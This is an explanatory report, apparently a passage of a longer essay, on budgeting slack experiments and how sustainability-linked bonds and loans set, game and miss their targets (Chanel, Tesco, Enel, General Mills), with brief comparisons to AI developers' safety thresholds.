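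Superiors can reduce slack without a veto if subordinates lose something by setting a low budget. *Using Budgets for Performance Evaluation* reports that slack disappeared when superiors used the same budgets to allocate resources and to judge performance. Effort and output also rose. When budgets did not affect resources, slack still fell if co-workers could see each other's budgets and performance.

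### Self-chosen goals with a bonus

People don't always set themselves easy targets. For *Goals (th)at Work?*, Goerg and Kube (2013) hired 105 people to find books in a German research library for three hours. Each received €22 plus performance pay. In one group, each person set a personal goal and earned a bonus of ten cents times that goal, but only if they reached it. People in another group earned ten cents for every book and faced no penalty for missing their goal.

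*The Dark Side of Monetary Bonuses* (Gonzalez-Jimenez, Dalton and Noussair, 2019) reports a similar comparison in a laboratory, where 161 students counted the zeros in tables of digits. About half of the students set goals. Everyone who set a goal earned 20 cents for each correct table, and some of them could also earn a bonus of 20 cents times their goal.

| Task and treatment of the goal | Average goal | Average output |
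|---|---|---|
| Finding books, bonus for reaching the goal | 102 | 116 |
| Finding books, no bonus for the goal | 144 | 117 |
| Counting zeros, bonus for reaching the goal | 37.5 | 42.9 |
| Counting zeros, no bonus for the goal | 48.8 | 47.6 |

In both experiments, people chose lower goals when money depended on reaching them. In the library, 64% of workers with a bonus reached their goal, compared with 32% of those without one. The library comparison is flawed because Goerg and Kube asked workers with a bonus to set a goal, but asked workers without a bonus how many books they expected to find and called the answer a goal. The counting experiment avoids this problem. One student set goals totalling 180 tables, which raised the average, but the median was also lower when money depended on the goal, at 38 tables compared with 45.

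A lower goal isn't necessarily dishonest, and the bonus may have made people more realistic. Library workers with a bonus chose goals that were on average 17 books above what their speed in a short trial implied, while the others' goals were 57 books above it. Gonzalez-Jimenez and colleagues explain the caution by loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. Someone who hates missing a bonus will choose a safer goal, which provides less motivation. Output was lower with the bonus in their experiment, but the evidence for that difference is weak, and the library workers produced almost the same amount with or without it.

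With a bonus at stake, average goals were 12% to 13% below average output in both experiments, a much smaller gap than the 41% slack in Stevens's study. The pay rules help explain this, because a higher goal brought a larger bonus and overly cautious workers therefore earned less. Most step-ups don't reward a more ambitious target in this way.

Goals also affected how hard people worked. Library workers who earned ten cents a book without any goal found 102 books on average, about 14 fewer than either group that chose its own goal. When the employer set an easy goal of 50 books, all 15 workers reached it but averaged only 92 books, fewer than the workers with no goal. That group was small, and its members earned nothing for books beyond the fiftieth. In *Paying with Self-Chosen Goals*, another laboratory test, men worked harder for a bonus tied to their own goal than for a piece rate, but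 the results for women did not match the prediction.

### From students to companies

Slack also exists outside the laboratory. In a 1973 survey by Onsi, cited by Schatzberg and Stevens, 80% of middle managers said they bargained for slack, and top managers had a rough idea of how much there was. Merchant's 1989 study of profit-centre managers found that corporations allowed slack as a reward for good performance. These studies make it more plausible that the laboratory results apply to companies, but they don't show that companies have the same amount of slack. Batt (2025), in *Empirical Budgeting Research in Accounting Journals*, reviewed 59 studies from 2003 to 2023 and found large gaps between the research and the problems companies face.

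The students in Stevens's experiment worked alone and anonymously for an hour. A company's target usually passes through several departments before anyone outside sees it, and the company's name stays attached to it for years. A company may be more careful than an individual because it has a reputation to protect, or less honest because no single employee feels responsible for the number. An experiment on individuals can't show which effect is stronger.

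Stevens compared his fully private condition, where slack reached 60%, to new or highly uncertain processes in which a manager has little idea what a subordinate can do. Frontier AI development looks like such a process to outsiders. But his students could easily forecast their own output, and a low budget cost the fictional company a few cents. AI developers don't know exactly where serious danger begins, and they may not learn that a threshold is too high until a disaster happens. The experiments involved no comparable risk, so they can't show whether the possibility of a catastrophe would make people set stricter limits.

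## How sustainability-linked bonds and loans are written

The students in the budgeting experiments chose only a number, but a company that sells a sustainability-linked bond also chooses what to measure, which year to use as the baseline, and when and how a missed target will cost it money. Most bond issuers publish their terms, so outsiders can check these choices. Loans are more private because borrowers and banks don't have to disclose the interest rates, the benchmarks for success or the penalties, according to The Examination, an investigative news outlet.

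### Metrics that leave out the main problem

The International Capital Market Association publishes a registry of KPIs that marks which are core to each industry. Sustainable Fitch, a ratings and data provider, used it to review the first 30 issuers of sustainability-linked bonds. Ng's *Green finance* reports that 47% included a KPI that was core to their business and 20% included a secondary one. Another 18% chose a core KPI but covered only part of it, for example by counting the emissions they controlled but not those from customers using their products.

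The Climate Bonds Initiative applied a stricter test to all 768 bonds in its market study. It checked, in order, whether a bond had a greenhouse gas target, whether the target avoided carbon offsets and measures based on revenue, and whether it covered the main emission sources in the issuer's industry. It then compared the bonds that passed with a path for their industry that would keep global warming well below 2°C. Testing stopped at a bond's first failure, so the table shows only that reason.

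| Result | Bonds | Amount ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| No greenhouse gas target | 320 | 73.3 |
| Target omits some important emissions | 200 | 110.5 |
| Target not public | 84 | 20.9 |
| Target measured against revenue | 20 | 9.5 |
| Target wholly or partly short of the climate path | 39 | 18.0 |
| Passed | 105 | 47.2 |

Only 14% of the bonds passed, and most of the others failed because of their choice of KPI or missing information. A bond tied to water use, women in management or even renewable electricity failed at the start, however demanding its target was. Only 144 bonds reached the comparison with a climate path, and 105 of them (73%) passed it. Some weak targets went undetected because bonds that failed earlier were never compared with a climate path.

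Incomplete coverage of emissions affected the most money. Seven of the ten largest issuers left Scope 3 emissions out of all or most of their bonds, although these were the largest share of emissions in their industries. The Climate Bonds Initiative suggests that partial coverage is the market's leading source of greenwashing, which makes companies look greener than they are. It adds that this may be unintentional, because Scope 3 emissions are hard to estimate.

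Bloomberg News found similar gaps when it analysed more than 100 bonds sold to European investors (also published by BusinessTech as *Greenwashing derailing climate goals*, 2022). The supermarket chain Tesco tied its bonds only to emissions from its own operations and purchased energy, which made up 1.6% of its footprint. Aeroporti di Roma, which runs Rome's airports, chose emissions from its employees' commutes and left out most flight emissions. The company replied that it could influence only some of the large sources and didn't want to make a binding commitment on aircraft. EQT, a Swedish private equity firm, had no climate targets when it issued its bond, so it promised to set one that an independent body would approve.

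Measures based on revenue cause a different problem. If a company raises prices by 10% and sells the same quantity, its emissions per dollar of sales fall by 9% without any change in emissions. Relatively few bonds failed for this reason.

### The quality of loan metrics

The most detailed evidence on loans comes from *Are sustainability-linked loans designed to effectively incentivize corporate sustainability?* (Auzepy, Bannier and Martin, 2023), which scored loans to European Union and US companies between 2017 and 2022 on six qualities that a lenders' association recommends. The average score was 3.47 out of 6.

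| Quality | Share of loans |
|---|---|
| KPI matches the borrower's sustainability strategy | 78% |
| KPI is likely to affect the borrower's finances | 58% |
| KPI is measurable | Vast majority |
| Clear benchmark for the KPI | 15% |
| Explicit interest penalty for missing the target | 40% |
| Independent check at least once a year | About half |

Lenders could usually measure whether a borrower had reached its target, but they rarely had a benchmark for judging whether the target was hard. In 17% of the loans, borrowers got a discount for meeting the target but faced no penalty for missing it. Loans with more KPIs tended to score lower, so having more goals did not indicate a stronger contract.

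The score for financial relevance came from an accounting standard that identifies the sustainability issues most likely to affect a company's profits, so a KPI could fail this test and still matter a great deal to the environment.

Auzepy and colleagues also compared the borrowers with similar companies that took ordinary loans. The borrowers' environmental and social ratings neither improved nor worsened after their first sustainability-linked loan, but these ratings are broad and could miss progress on a loan's specific KPI. Around the announcement of a loan, US borrowers' share prices fell by an average of 0.49% relative to what would be expected from market movements, while European borrowers' share prices hardly changed. Shareholders therefore don't seem to have treated the loans as a credible sign of commitment.

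### Targets close to the baseline

A company can choose a relevant KPI and still set a target that takes little effort to meet. In *Impacts on the characteristics of the financing* (2025), the law firm CMS gives the example of a company whose workforce is 51% male and 49% female. Equal numbers of men and women would not be an ambitious target for this company because it has almost reached that point.

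Tesco's target looked much larger. The company promised to cut its operational emissions by 60% between 2015 and 2025, but the 2015 baseline let it count six years of earlier reductions. Bloomberg reported that by 2021 Tesco had already made 90% of the promised cut, which left about six percentage points to go. Tesco declined to comment.

Other targets required less than companies were already doing. The drug maker Teva could reach its target for direct emissions by cutting them more slowly than before, although it said its targets matched global climate goals. Bloomberg classed more than half of the targets in European bonds issued up to April 2022 as business as usual. That judgement depends on whether past trends would have continued, which is uncertain for a company that has already made its cheapest cuts.

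The Climate Bonds Initiative used reports from the 50 largest non-government issuers to find that some had met their targets before the sale. By late 2023, issuers had already reached all the targets in 12% of the sampled bonds. The gas network company Snam, for example, had already met a target for Scope 1 and 2 emissions that was not due to be tested until 2030, which suggests the target was too low. Some of the companies may still have made real progress after the sale.

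### Chanel's bonds of 2020

Bloomberg's best-known example of a company that met a target in advance was the fashion company Chanel. Chanel sold two €300 million bonds in October 2020, according to the *Prospectus* (2020) from its financing subsidiary, Chanel Ceres. The bond due in 2026 was tied to a target of using only renewable electricity by the end of 2025. The bond due in 2031 was tied to targets of cutting Scope 1 and 2 emissions by 50% and Scope 3 emissions by 10% between 2018 and 2030.

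Bloomberg reported that Chanel's Scope 3 emissions were already 21% below the 2018 baseline when the company sold the bonds, more than twice the cut it had promised. Chanel replied that it was still finalising its 2019 data at the time.

The outside reviewer's report, VE's *Second Party Opinion on Chanel's Sustainability-Linked Bond Framework* (2020), supports part of this account. It lists Scope 3 emissions of 829,000 tonnes in 2018 and a target of 746,100 tonnes, but no figure for 2019, which fits Chanel's explanation. With only one year of data, VE could not identify a trend. It still rated the target "robust", the second-highest of its four grades. VE noted that the Science Based Targets initiative had approved the company's targets, but found the Scope 3 target less ambitious than those of rivals such as Kering and L'Oréal.

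Chanel's later figures complicate the story.

| Date | Scope 3 emissions (tonnes) | Change from 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 baseline | 829,000 | |
| At the sale, from Bloomberg's percentage | About 655,000 | −21% |
| 2023 | 1,023,000 | +23% |
| 2024 | 926,000 | +12% |
| Target for 2030 | 746,100 | −10% |

The figures for 2023 and 2024 come from Chanel's *Sustainability-Linked Bond Update 2024*. Chanel would have to cut its 2024 emissions by another 19% to reach a target it had apparently passed in 2020. Leatherbiz's *Growth for Chanel in 2025* reports a further 10% fall in Scope 3 emissions in 2025. If the emissions the bond covers fell by the same percentage, they would be back near their 2018 level and still well above the target.

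A target that a company has already met can therefore become hard again if the business grows. Some of the change may also come from measurement, because Chanel has revised its methods and the factors it uses to convert purchases into emissions. The case is good evidence that investors bought a bond whose target was a smaller emissions cut than the company had already made. It is weaker evidence that Chanel planned this, and it doesn't show that the company will avoid the penalty.

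The choice of baseline also affects Chanel's apparent progress. Its wider climate reporting uses a 2021 baseline, against which its Scope 3 emissions had fallen by 10%, according to ESG Dive. Against the bond's 2018 baseline, emissions had risen by 12% by 2024. The two measures don't cover exactly the same activities, so the baseline may not explain the whole difference.

The electricity target was easier for Chanel to control. Renewable sources supplied 41% of its electricity in 2019, and VE's report lists an interim goal of 97% for 2021. Chanel therefore planned to do nearly all of the work within about a year of the sale, leaving four more years for the last three percentage points. Missing the interim goal carried no penalty. Chanel reached 100% by the end of 2025, according to Leatherbiz.

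Failure would have cost little in either case. NordSIP, an investment news site, lists one-off payments of 0.5% of the amount borrowed for the 2026 bond and 0.75% for the 2031 bond. These come to €1.5 million and €2.25 million.

### Late target dates

A company can reduce its possible step-up penalty by choosing a later test date, because fewer interest payments remain afterwards. For a bond with the same size, length and step-up as General Mills's, the maximum penalty is $8 million if it starts 36% of the way through the bond's life and $5.4 million if it starts 57% of the way through.

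*Structural Loopholes in Sustainability-Linked Bonds* (Ul Haq and Doumbia, 2022), a World Bank paper on 208 bonds issued up to the end of 2021, compared step-ups, which raise the interest rate if the company misses its target, with step-downs, which lower the rate if it succeeds. An issuer gains from a late target date with a step-up and from an early one with a step-down. Target dates fell on average 57% of the way through the bond's life for step-ups and 36% for step-downs. This gap of 21 percentage points shrank to 13 after Ul Haq and Doumbia adjusted for differences between bonds and companies.

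The direction fits the theory that issuers try to limit their penalties, but the sample contained only 19 step-downs to compare with 229 step-ups. Just 80 penalties had the data needed for the full set of adjustments. General Mills is a counterexample, since it tested its target 36% of the way through its bond's life, as early as the average step-down.

Ul Haq and Doumbia also found that bonds with larger step-ups had later target dates. An extra 0.25 percentage points was associated with a delay of about 11% of the bond's life. They interpret this as an attempt to offset the larger penalties. But investors might also demand a larger step-up to compensate for a late date, which leaves fewer payments at the higher rate. Late dates can also be innocent, since many companies already have public climate goals for 2025 or 2030 and use the same years in their bonds.

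High emitters chose very slightly later dates. An extra 10 million tonnes of annual emissions was associated with a delay of at most 1.3% of the bond's life, or less than seven weeks on a ten-year bond. The delay could mean that companies with more to fear from a penalty protected themselves against it.

### Repaying a bond before the penalty

Many issuers have a call option, which lets them repay a bond early. A company that expects to miss its target could repay the bond before the higher interest begins, or soon afterwards.

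Ul Haq and Doumbia found call options in 65% of sustainability-linked bonds, compared with 23% of corporate green bonds and 12% of ordinary corporate bonds. Most of these options are of little use for avoiding a penalty. Some can be used only in the last three months of a bond's life. Others, including the one in Chanel's bonds, are "make-whole" options, which require the company to compensate investors for the interest they would have received. Excluding both types left 40 bonds, or 19% of the sample, whose issuers could use the option to reduce a penalty.

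Of the bonds with a step-up and an option to repay early, fewer than half charged the company extra for repaying early with its target unmet. The average one-time charge was 0.154% of the amount borrowed, while the average step-up was 0.312 percentage points a year. At these rates, a company with a $500 million bond could pay $770,000 once to avoid $1.56 million a year in extra interest.

The timing of the options is suggestive. About a third of these bonds first allowed repayment in the six months after the target date, more than in any other six-month period. Only 17.5% first allowed it later. The other evidence is mixed. Neither bonds with larger penalties nor those from high emitters were reliably more likely to have such an option. Companies with weak credit ratings included the options most often, in 46% of their bonds, compared with 11% for companies with strong ratings.

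Research by the Anthropocene Fixed Income Institute, described by the Climate Bonds Initiative, weakens the suspicion further. The institute compared sustainability-linked bonds with similar ordinary bonds. It found no material difference in how many had call options, and the dates when the options could first be used were similar. The large gap in Ul Haq and Doumbia's figures may therefore come partly from differences between the companies that issue each kind of bond.

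Repaying early also means borrowing again at current interest rates. If those rates have risen by one percentage point, a company that calls its bond to avoid a step-up of 0.25 points loses money. Calling the bond becomes more attractive when rates fall. In 2023, BloombergNEF, a research firm, found that issuers could redeem a quarter of 111 bonds before any penalty began, according to InvestmentNews' *ESG-linked bonds add clauses that let them escape financial penalties*. These studies establish that companies can avoid penalties by repaying early, but when Ul Haq and Doumbia wrote, the bonds were too new to show whether companies would do so.

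### Clauses that change the target

A recalculation clause lets an issuer adjust its target or baseline after certain events, such as a merger, a change in the law or a new method of measuring emissions. The clause is meant to keep the figures comparable when a business changes, as was General Mills's restated baseline.

The clause is fair only if the target changes with the baseline. The Climate Bonds Initiative gives the example of a company that sells part of its business and lowers its baseline from 8,000 tonnes to 7,000. The original target of 4,000 tonnes was a 50% cut, but it would be only a 43% cut from the new baseline. In the example, the company lowers the target to 3,300 tonnes, a 53% cut.

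In practice, issuers were often less clear. Several didn't explain how a restatement affected the targets of their existing bonds, and a couple seem to have restated their emissions without saying so in their main reports. Chanel's prospectus allows the company to change what a KPI covers and the level of a target after a material change in the business, and Chanel promises to tell investors about such changes in its annual report.

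Two other clauses can remove a penalty or make it less likely. One excuses a company that misses its target because of a change in laws or policies. The other lets it leave acquisitions and certain investments out of the calculation. Few contracts withhold the benefit when outside events help a company meet its target. A company might avoid a penalty because a government delayed a wind farm, yet keep its lower interest rate if the national grid became cleaner without its help.

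Some terms have become stricter. CMS found that more than half of the 215 bonds in its study also impose the penalty if the company fails to measure its KPI or publish the required report, and that this proportion is growing. Under these terms, a company can't escape the penalty by staying silent. Many of these bonds also impose it if the outside verifier has reservations. Missing a target still doesn't count as a default, so investors can't demand their money back.

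### Why reviewers approve targets that fail the climate test

Outside reviewers rated more than three-quarters of the targets in the CMS study "ambitious" or "very ambitious." Only 14% of the bonds in the Climate Bonds Initiative's study passed its screening. The two results are compatible because the studies assessed different things in different samples.

A reviewer normally accepts the company's chosen KPI and checks whether the target compares well with past performance, competitors and recognised standards. A bond that promises many more women in management can therefore earn a reviewer's top rating and fail the first step of the Climate Bonds screening. Among bonds with a suitable climate KPI, 73% of those that reached the last step passed it, which is close to the reviewers' figure. The similarity may be a coincidence, but it suggests that much of the disagreement is about what companies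 measure rather than how far they promise to go. For AI safety frameworks, this makes the choice of which dangers to cover as important as how high each threshold is set.

Neither result shows how many targets go beyond business as usual. The Climate Bonds Initiative compared targets with what the climate requires, and a company in a fast-improving industry might meet that standard without extra effort. Reviewers are supposed to consider business as usual but can't always. VE had only two years of figures for Chanel's Scope 1 and 2 emissions, which had risen by 3%. VE wrote that it could not judge whether the target went beyond business as usual, but still rated the target "robust".

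The high share of good ratings may also reflect which bonds reach the market. A company that expects a poor rating can improve its target or abandon the sale. Good ratings would then be common even if every reviewer were strict.

### The defence of flexible terms

A green bond suits a company that needs to pay for a specific project, such as a wind farm or an efficient building. A cement or steel maker may have no such project ready, even though its emissions matter far more, but it can still sell a sustainability-linked bond, which doesn't have to fund a green project. If every contract required immediate alignment with climate goals, the heaviest emitters might stay out of the market and make no enforceable promise.

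The Climate Bonds Initiative accepts much of this argument. Its screening passed 12 bonds even though the issuers' emissions were still too high, because those emissions were falling by the required percentage and the issuers had credible plans. The argument supports flexibility about a company's starting point and its use of the money, but it doesn't justify letting a supermarket leave out 98% of its footprint or letting a company exit before its target is tested. Holcim, a large cement producer, accepted a step-up of 1.5 percentage points on one target, six times the usual size, and scored highest of the 50 issuers on the quality of its published climate plans.

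Some bankers defend even modest targets as a way to keep companies to their existing plans. Susan Barron of Barclays told Bloomberg that the bonds were about "holding them accountable" and not about creating incentives. This purpose is reasonable but more modest than the one in the International Capital Market Association's guidance, and it gives investors little reason to accept a lower interest rate. Issuers may still act when the terms are weak. Berrada and colleagues found that companies reduced their emissions about seven percentage points a year faster after selling these bonds than companies that had not issued any.

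Contracts also improved. Bonds that passed the Climate Bonds screening made up 35% of the money raised in the first eleven months of 2023, compared with 17% since the market began. More issuers included greenhouse gas targets, and some that had sold weak bonds before wrote better ones. A few large sales, including several by the government of Chile, helped raise the 2023 share, so the increase may overstate how much the typical contract improved.

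The change was clearest in food and agriculture. In 2021, the year of the General Mills bond, companies in this sector issued $7.3 billion of bonds whose targets covered only some of their important emissions, and none that passed the screening. In 2023, they issued no bonds with such partial targets and $3.8 billion that passed. Bonds without any greenhouse gas target fell from $2.5 billion to $0.7 billion. The total across these groups more than halved, so part of the improvement may have come from companies with weaker targets leaving the market.

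## How often bond targets are missed, predicted and actual

A bond's terms don't show whether the company would have reached its target anyway. One way to find out is to estimate the chance of a miss from the company's past figures. Since 2022, bonds have also begun to reach their first test dates, so these estimates can be compared with actual results.

### Estimating the chance of a miss

Many issuers publish several years of KPI figures before selling a bond. Feldhütter and colleagues used these figures to calculate the KPI's drift (its average change per year) and its randomness (how widely the yearly changes scatter around that average). They assumed that the KPI would change each future year by the drift plus a random amount drawn from a bell curve. Good and bad years partly cancel out, so uncertainty about the KPI's future value grows with the square root of time.

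For a KPI that should fall, such as emissions, the chance of missing the target is

Φ((G + μT − K) ÷ (σ√T))

G is the latest value, μ the drift, T the number of years until the test, K the target and σ the randomness. The first bracket measures how far above the target the KPI will be if it follows its trend, and the second measures the uncertainty by that date. Φ turns the ratio into a probability.

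General Mills's emissions fell by 0.17 million tonnes in 2019 and rose by 0.04 million in 2020. They therefore fell by an average of 0.065 million tonnes a year, with a standard deviation of about 0.15 million. Five more years at that average would take emissions from 0.75 million tonnes to about 0.43 million, which is 0.16 million below the target of 0.59 million. But the standard deviation over five years is 0.33 million tonnes, about twice that margin, so the chance of a miss is 31%.

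Companies may also change their behaviour after selling a bond, so Feldhütter and colleagues repeated the calculation for two scenarios that were more optimistic. In the first, the company doubles its past pace of improvement, or stops getting worse if its KPI was moving in the wrong direction. In the second, it also halves the randomness in its KPI, for example by monitoring progress more closely. The table applies the formula to General Mills and compares the results with the study's averages.

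| Assumption about the company after the sale | General Mills, from its own figures | Average in the study |
|---|---|---|
| Same pace as before | 31% | 39% |
| Twice the pace | 7% | 14% |
| Twice the pace, half the randomness | Under 1% | 14% |

An estimate for a single company is imprecise. General Mills's drift is estimated from only two yearly changes, so its standard error, about 0.1 million tonnes, is larger than the drift itself. To reduce this noise, Feldhütter and colleagues gave a company's own estimate a weight of 25% and the sample average 75%. This weighting would raise General Mills's estimated chance of a miss from 31% to about 37%.

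### Whether these chances mean the targets were easy

Feldhütter and colleagues conclude that companies set targets that are "easy to reach". Only the 39% figure tests this directly, because it is calculated on the assumption that companies carry on as before. In their model, a company has a 50% chance of missing a target that lies on its past trend, since random changes are as likely to help as to hurt. The 39% average therefore means that targets were somewhat easier than the trend, but a company that changed nothing would still miss about two times in five.

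The 14% figure is the chance of failure for a company that has already doubled its pace, so it could be low even if the target was hard to begin with. The 25-percentage-point gap between the two figures is more informative because it measures how much doubling the pace raises the chance of success. For a company facing a penalty worth $5.8 million, as in the General Mills bond, that increase would justify spending only about $1.5 million on the effort.

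The estimates come from 51 bonds that would pay investors extra after a miss. Feldhütter and colleagues excluded bonds that the issuer could easily repay early and included only issuers that also had comparable ordinary bonds, so the sample may not represent the whole market. They averaged daily estimates from 2020 to 2024, updating them as new KPI figures appeared, so a company that made rapid progress after the sale lowered the average even if its target had looked hard when it was chosen.

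### Which companies have missed

Electricity producers were the first companies to miss their targets. The Greek utility Public Power Corporation missed its targets in 2022, according to *SLBs are missing targets. Good*, an opinion article in the financial publication GlobalCapital. The Polish refiner PKN Orlen also had to pay step-ups, on two bonds whose target was a sustainability rating.

The largest miss came from Enel, an Italian energy company that pioneered these bonds and became their biggest corporate issuer. Enel missed its target for Scope 1 emissions per unit of electricity generated. According to IPE, a magazine for pension investors, this raised the coupon by 0.25 percentage points in April 2024 on ten bonds, which made up about a third of the €29.5 billion of such debt Enel had issued. Feldhütter and colleagues put the cost at €25 million, or 0.44% of Enel's interest expenses.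 General Mills would have faced a penalty of about the same size relative to its own interest expenses.

Axpo, Switzerland's largest power producer, promised to install 1,500 megawatts of renewable capacity by September 2024 and 2,300 by September 2025. It missed both targets and accepted step-ups on three bonds, Net Zero Investor reported. IPE (2025) put the shortfall at 34% and the estimated cost at 3.84 million Swiss francs. The company blamed slow permits and geopolitical instability.

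Companies in other industries then missed targets too. Air France-KLM and the hotel group Accor missed emissions targets, according to Sustainable Investor's *Missed Targets Show a Debt Market in Transition*. The airline blamed late aircraft deliveries and longer flight routes, while Accor gave no detailed explanation. The car rental firm Europcar, the Italian utility A2A and the French manufacturer Legrand also missed targets, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Hundreds of Companies Have to Meet ESG Goals This Year* (2025). LGT Wealth Management describes a step-up on a bond from the Spanish oil company Repsol.

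Other companies comfortably exceeded their targets. Tesco's *Satisfaction of 2029 ESG Note GHG KPI Condition*, a July 2026 notice to investors, reports a 68% cut in greenhouse gas emissions against a required 60%. Bloomberg had calculated that Tesco was only about six percentage points short of its target in 2021. Tesco has since cut roughly 14 points, much more than the bond required. General Mills also far exceeded its bond's requirement, with a 55% cut.

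### How many targets companies have missed

Well-known misses can't show how common misses are, because companies that meet their targets attract less attention. Sustainable Investor reported that the Anthropocene Fixed Income Institute analysed 17 bonds in 2024 and found that four (24%) had missed their targets. That rate is between the study's estimates of 14% and 39%, but the sample is so small that the 95% confidence interval, about 7% to 50%, includes both.

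The rate also depends on whether analysts count bonds or companies. The institute's four misses can't include all ten of the Enel bonds whose coupons rose that year. If none of them were in its sample, adding them would raise the rate from 24% to 52%, although all ten penalties came from one company missing one target. Counting companies would better measure how often issuers miss targets, whereas counting bonds shows how often investors receive a penalty payment.

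The results for 2025 should be much more informative. The institute counted more than 250 bonds with deadlines that year, compared with about 24 in 2024, according to Bloomberg Tax. The best available indication of the outcome comes from the asset manager PIMCO, which told Sustainable Investor that most bonds with a 2025 test date were still on track. "Most" could mean a miss rate of 10% or 45%, so the statement rules out only widespread failure.

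An earlier count by the bank NatWest has the same weakness, because it relies on forecasts. It found 86% of selected European and American bonds on track at the end of 2022, according to Feldhütter and colleagues. The remaining 14% matches the lower estimate, but the companies had not yet faced most of the tests.

### Why a miss doesn't prove ambition

Before Enel's result, GlobalCapital welcomed the prospect of more missed targets, arguing that frequent misses would give investors more reason to believe the targets are ambitious. Jo Richardson, head of research at the Anthropocene Fixed Income Institute, made a more modest claim, telling Sustainable Investor that "missing targets should be plausible" for the bonds to work. Her claim is sound, because a target that a company cannot miss gives it no incentive to improve.

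The figures don't fully support GlobalCapital's argument. If each of the 250 bonds tested in 2025 had a 14% chance of missing its target, about 35 would miss. At 39%, about 98 would. Either number would lead to many stories of failure in the financial press, yet both rates come from a study that describes the targets as easy.

Bad luck can cause a company to miss an easy target, and one event can hurt many companies at once. S&P Global (2023) cited Barclays research that found several issuers at risk of higher coupons because of the war in Ukraine and the resulting energy crisis. A cluster of misses among electricity producers in those years is therefore weak evidence about how demanding their targets were.

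Companies may also miss targets because they neglect them. Michaël Soued, a portfolio manager at Ostrum Asset Management, told Sustainable Investor that current penalties are too small to move large companies with substantial cash flows. He thinks the real deterrent is the higher cost of selling bonds after a miss. A company that doesn't expect this higher cost could ignore its target and pay the step-up, which would add to the miss rate even if the target wasn't ambitious.

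A company's progress relative to its past pace is better evidence of how ambitious its target was than whether it met the target. If Axpo installed renewable capacity twice as fast as before and still fell 34% short, its target was probably ambitious. The same shortfall suggests obstacles or a lack of effort if the company slowed down. A company's explanation can help investors distinguish these causes if they can check it, as with late aircraft deliveries. PKN Orlen's miss is harder to interpret because its target was a rating, which can change without any change in emissions.

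GlobalCapital also hoped that misses would win investors over and lead them to reward ambitious issuers with cheaper debt. But annual sales in the European Union have fallen by more than two-thirds since 2021, according to de Witte's *Is it time to regulate sustainability-linked bonds?* (2026). The misses may not have caused this, since ABN AMRO attributes the decline to poor economic conditions as well as doubts about credibility.

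Misses may lead to easier targets. IPE's *Sustainability-linked bond market looks for 2026 breakthrough* expected issuers to set "more realistic ambitions" after a string of failures. De Witte points out that the market has no agreed way to measure how ambitious a target is, so a company that sets a hard target can't easily prove that the target is hard. The company runs a greater risk of public failure without a dependable reward.

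### The dispute over a free lunch

If investors overpay for these bonds, a company can profit from an easy target, or even from a hard one it does not intend to meet. In *Who Pays for Sustainability?*, Kölbel and Lambillon (2023) found that the average issuer saved more in interest than the largest penalty it could owe. The issuer would come out ahead even if it was certain to miss its target, which became known as a "free lunch".

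The estimated interest saving is about 0.215 percentage points a year, or $10.75 million over ten years on a bond like General Mills's. Missing the target would cost just under $7 million, so the company would gain almost $4 million even if it did nothing to achieve the cut it promised.

Feldhütter and colleagues found no such free lunch, and Berrada and colleagues' result differed from both. The three studies compared the bonds with different benchmarks.

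| Study | Benchmark | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kölbel and Lambillon | An ordinary bond from the same company, using both bonds' yields when sold | Average saving exceeds the largest possible penalty |
| Feldhütter and colleagues | Ordinary bonds from the same company, traded on the same day | No evidence of mispricing on average |
| Berrada and colleagues | Bonds from the same industry with the same credit rating, compared with the price at sale | 36% overpriced and 53% underpriced |

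The first method has a problem with timing. On average, companies sold the sustainability-linked bond 528 days after the ordinary one. The average sale date was March 2020 for the ordinary bonds, when the Covid-19 pandemic shook financial markets, and September 2021 for the sustainability-linked bonds, when markets were much calmer. Companies could therefore have borrowed more cheaply in 2021 even without a sustainability target. Berrada and colleagues add that comparing yields without allowing for the penalty can show a discount that doesn't exist, since investors may accept a lower coupon in return for a chance of extra interest later.

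Feldhütter and colleagues avoided the timing problem by comparing prices on the same day. For each sustainability-linked bond, they used two ordinary bonds from the same company, usually one maturing earlier and one later, to estimate the yield of an ordinary bond with the same maturity. Investors paid $0.58 more per $100 of face value for the sustainability-linked bond. The possible penalties added up to about $1.04, so an issuer that was certain to miss would lose money on average.

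Only about $0.06 of the extra price came from the sustainability label. Feldhütter and colleagues isolated this amount by studying 24 bonds whose issuers would donate to charity or buy carbon offsets if they missed their targets. Investors in those bonds receive no extra cash after a miss, so any higher price must reflect the label.

The other $0.52 is half of the maximum penalty, roughly what investors would pay if they expected a 50% chance of a miss, which is higher than the model's estimate of 39%. Feldhütter and colleagues suggest that investors pay extra because the bonds insure them against sustainability risks, but investors may simply have thought the targets were harder to meet than the model implies. Both explanations are uncertain, because the $0.58 premium disappears after adjusting for how actively the bonds trade.

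The label lowered the yield by only 0.01 to 0.02 percentage points. For a $500 million bond, that saves the company $50,000 to $100,000 a year. If this estimate is right, the saving gives most companies little reason to game their targets, although they may still value the publicity.

Some issuers may have done better at the initial sale. Berrada and colleagues call a bond overpriced if it costs more than it would be worth with the penalty guaranteed, and underpriced if it costs less than it would be worth with no penalty. Only 11% of the bonds fell between these limits, which suggests that the benchmark is noisy. Feldhütter and colleagues note that companies with the same credit rating can have quite different yields.

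Still, the measure seems to detect actual overpricing, because bonds that it classed as more overpriced earned lower returns over the next 20 trading days. When such a bond was large relative to the company's market value, the company's shares also tended to rise, which suggests that shareholders gained at the expense of bond investors. Later trading largely corrected the mispricing, so Feldhütter and colleagues could find fair prices on average even if some companies had sold their bonds for too much.

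### Emissions after the sale

Whether issuers cut emissions faster matters more for the climate than bond prices or missed targets. Berrada and colleagues measured emissions intensity, which is Scope 1 and 2 emissions divided by sales. They compared how it changed at companies before and after they sold a sustainability-linked bond with how it changed at companies that sold none. After the sale, issuers' intensity fell six to seven percentage points a year faster than other companies', roughly double the usual pace.

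From the year of the sale onwards, issuers' emissions intensity fell by an average of 13% a year, compared with 5% at other companies, but their total emissions fell by only 3% a year, compared with 2% elsewhere. These averages imply that issuers' sales grew by roughly 11% a year, which would account for most of the fall in intensity. In Berrada and colleagues' adjusted estimates, issuers mostly did better than other companies on total emissions, but the differences were not consistently statistically significant.

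Inflation may explain part of the gap. Utilities sold more of these bonds than any other industry in the sample, which covers emissions from 2018 to 2023. Higher electricity prices would lower a utility's emissions intensity (emissions divided by revenue) even if its emissions didn't fall. The main comparison adjusts for differences between years and between industries, but not for a price rise that affects one industry in a particular year.

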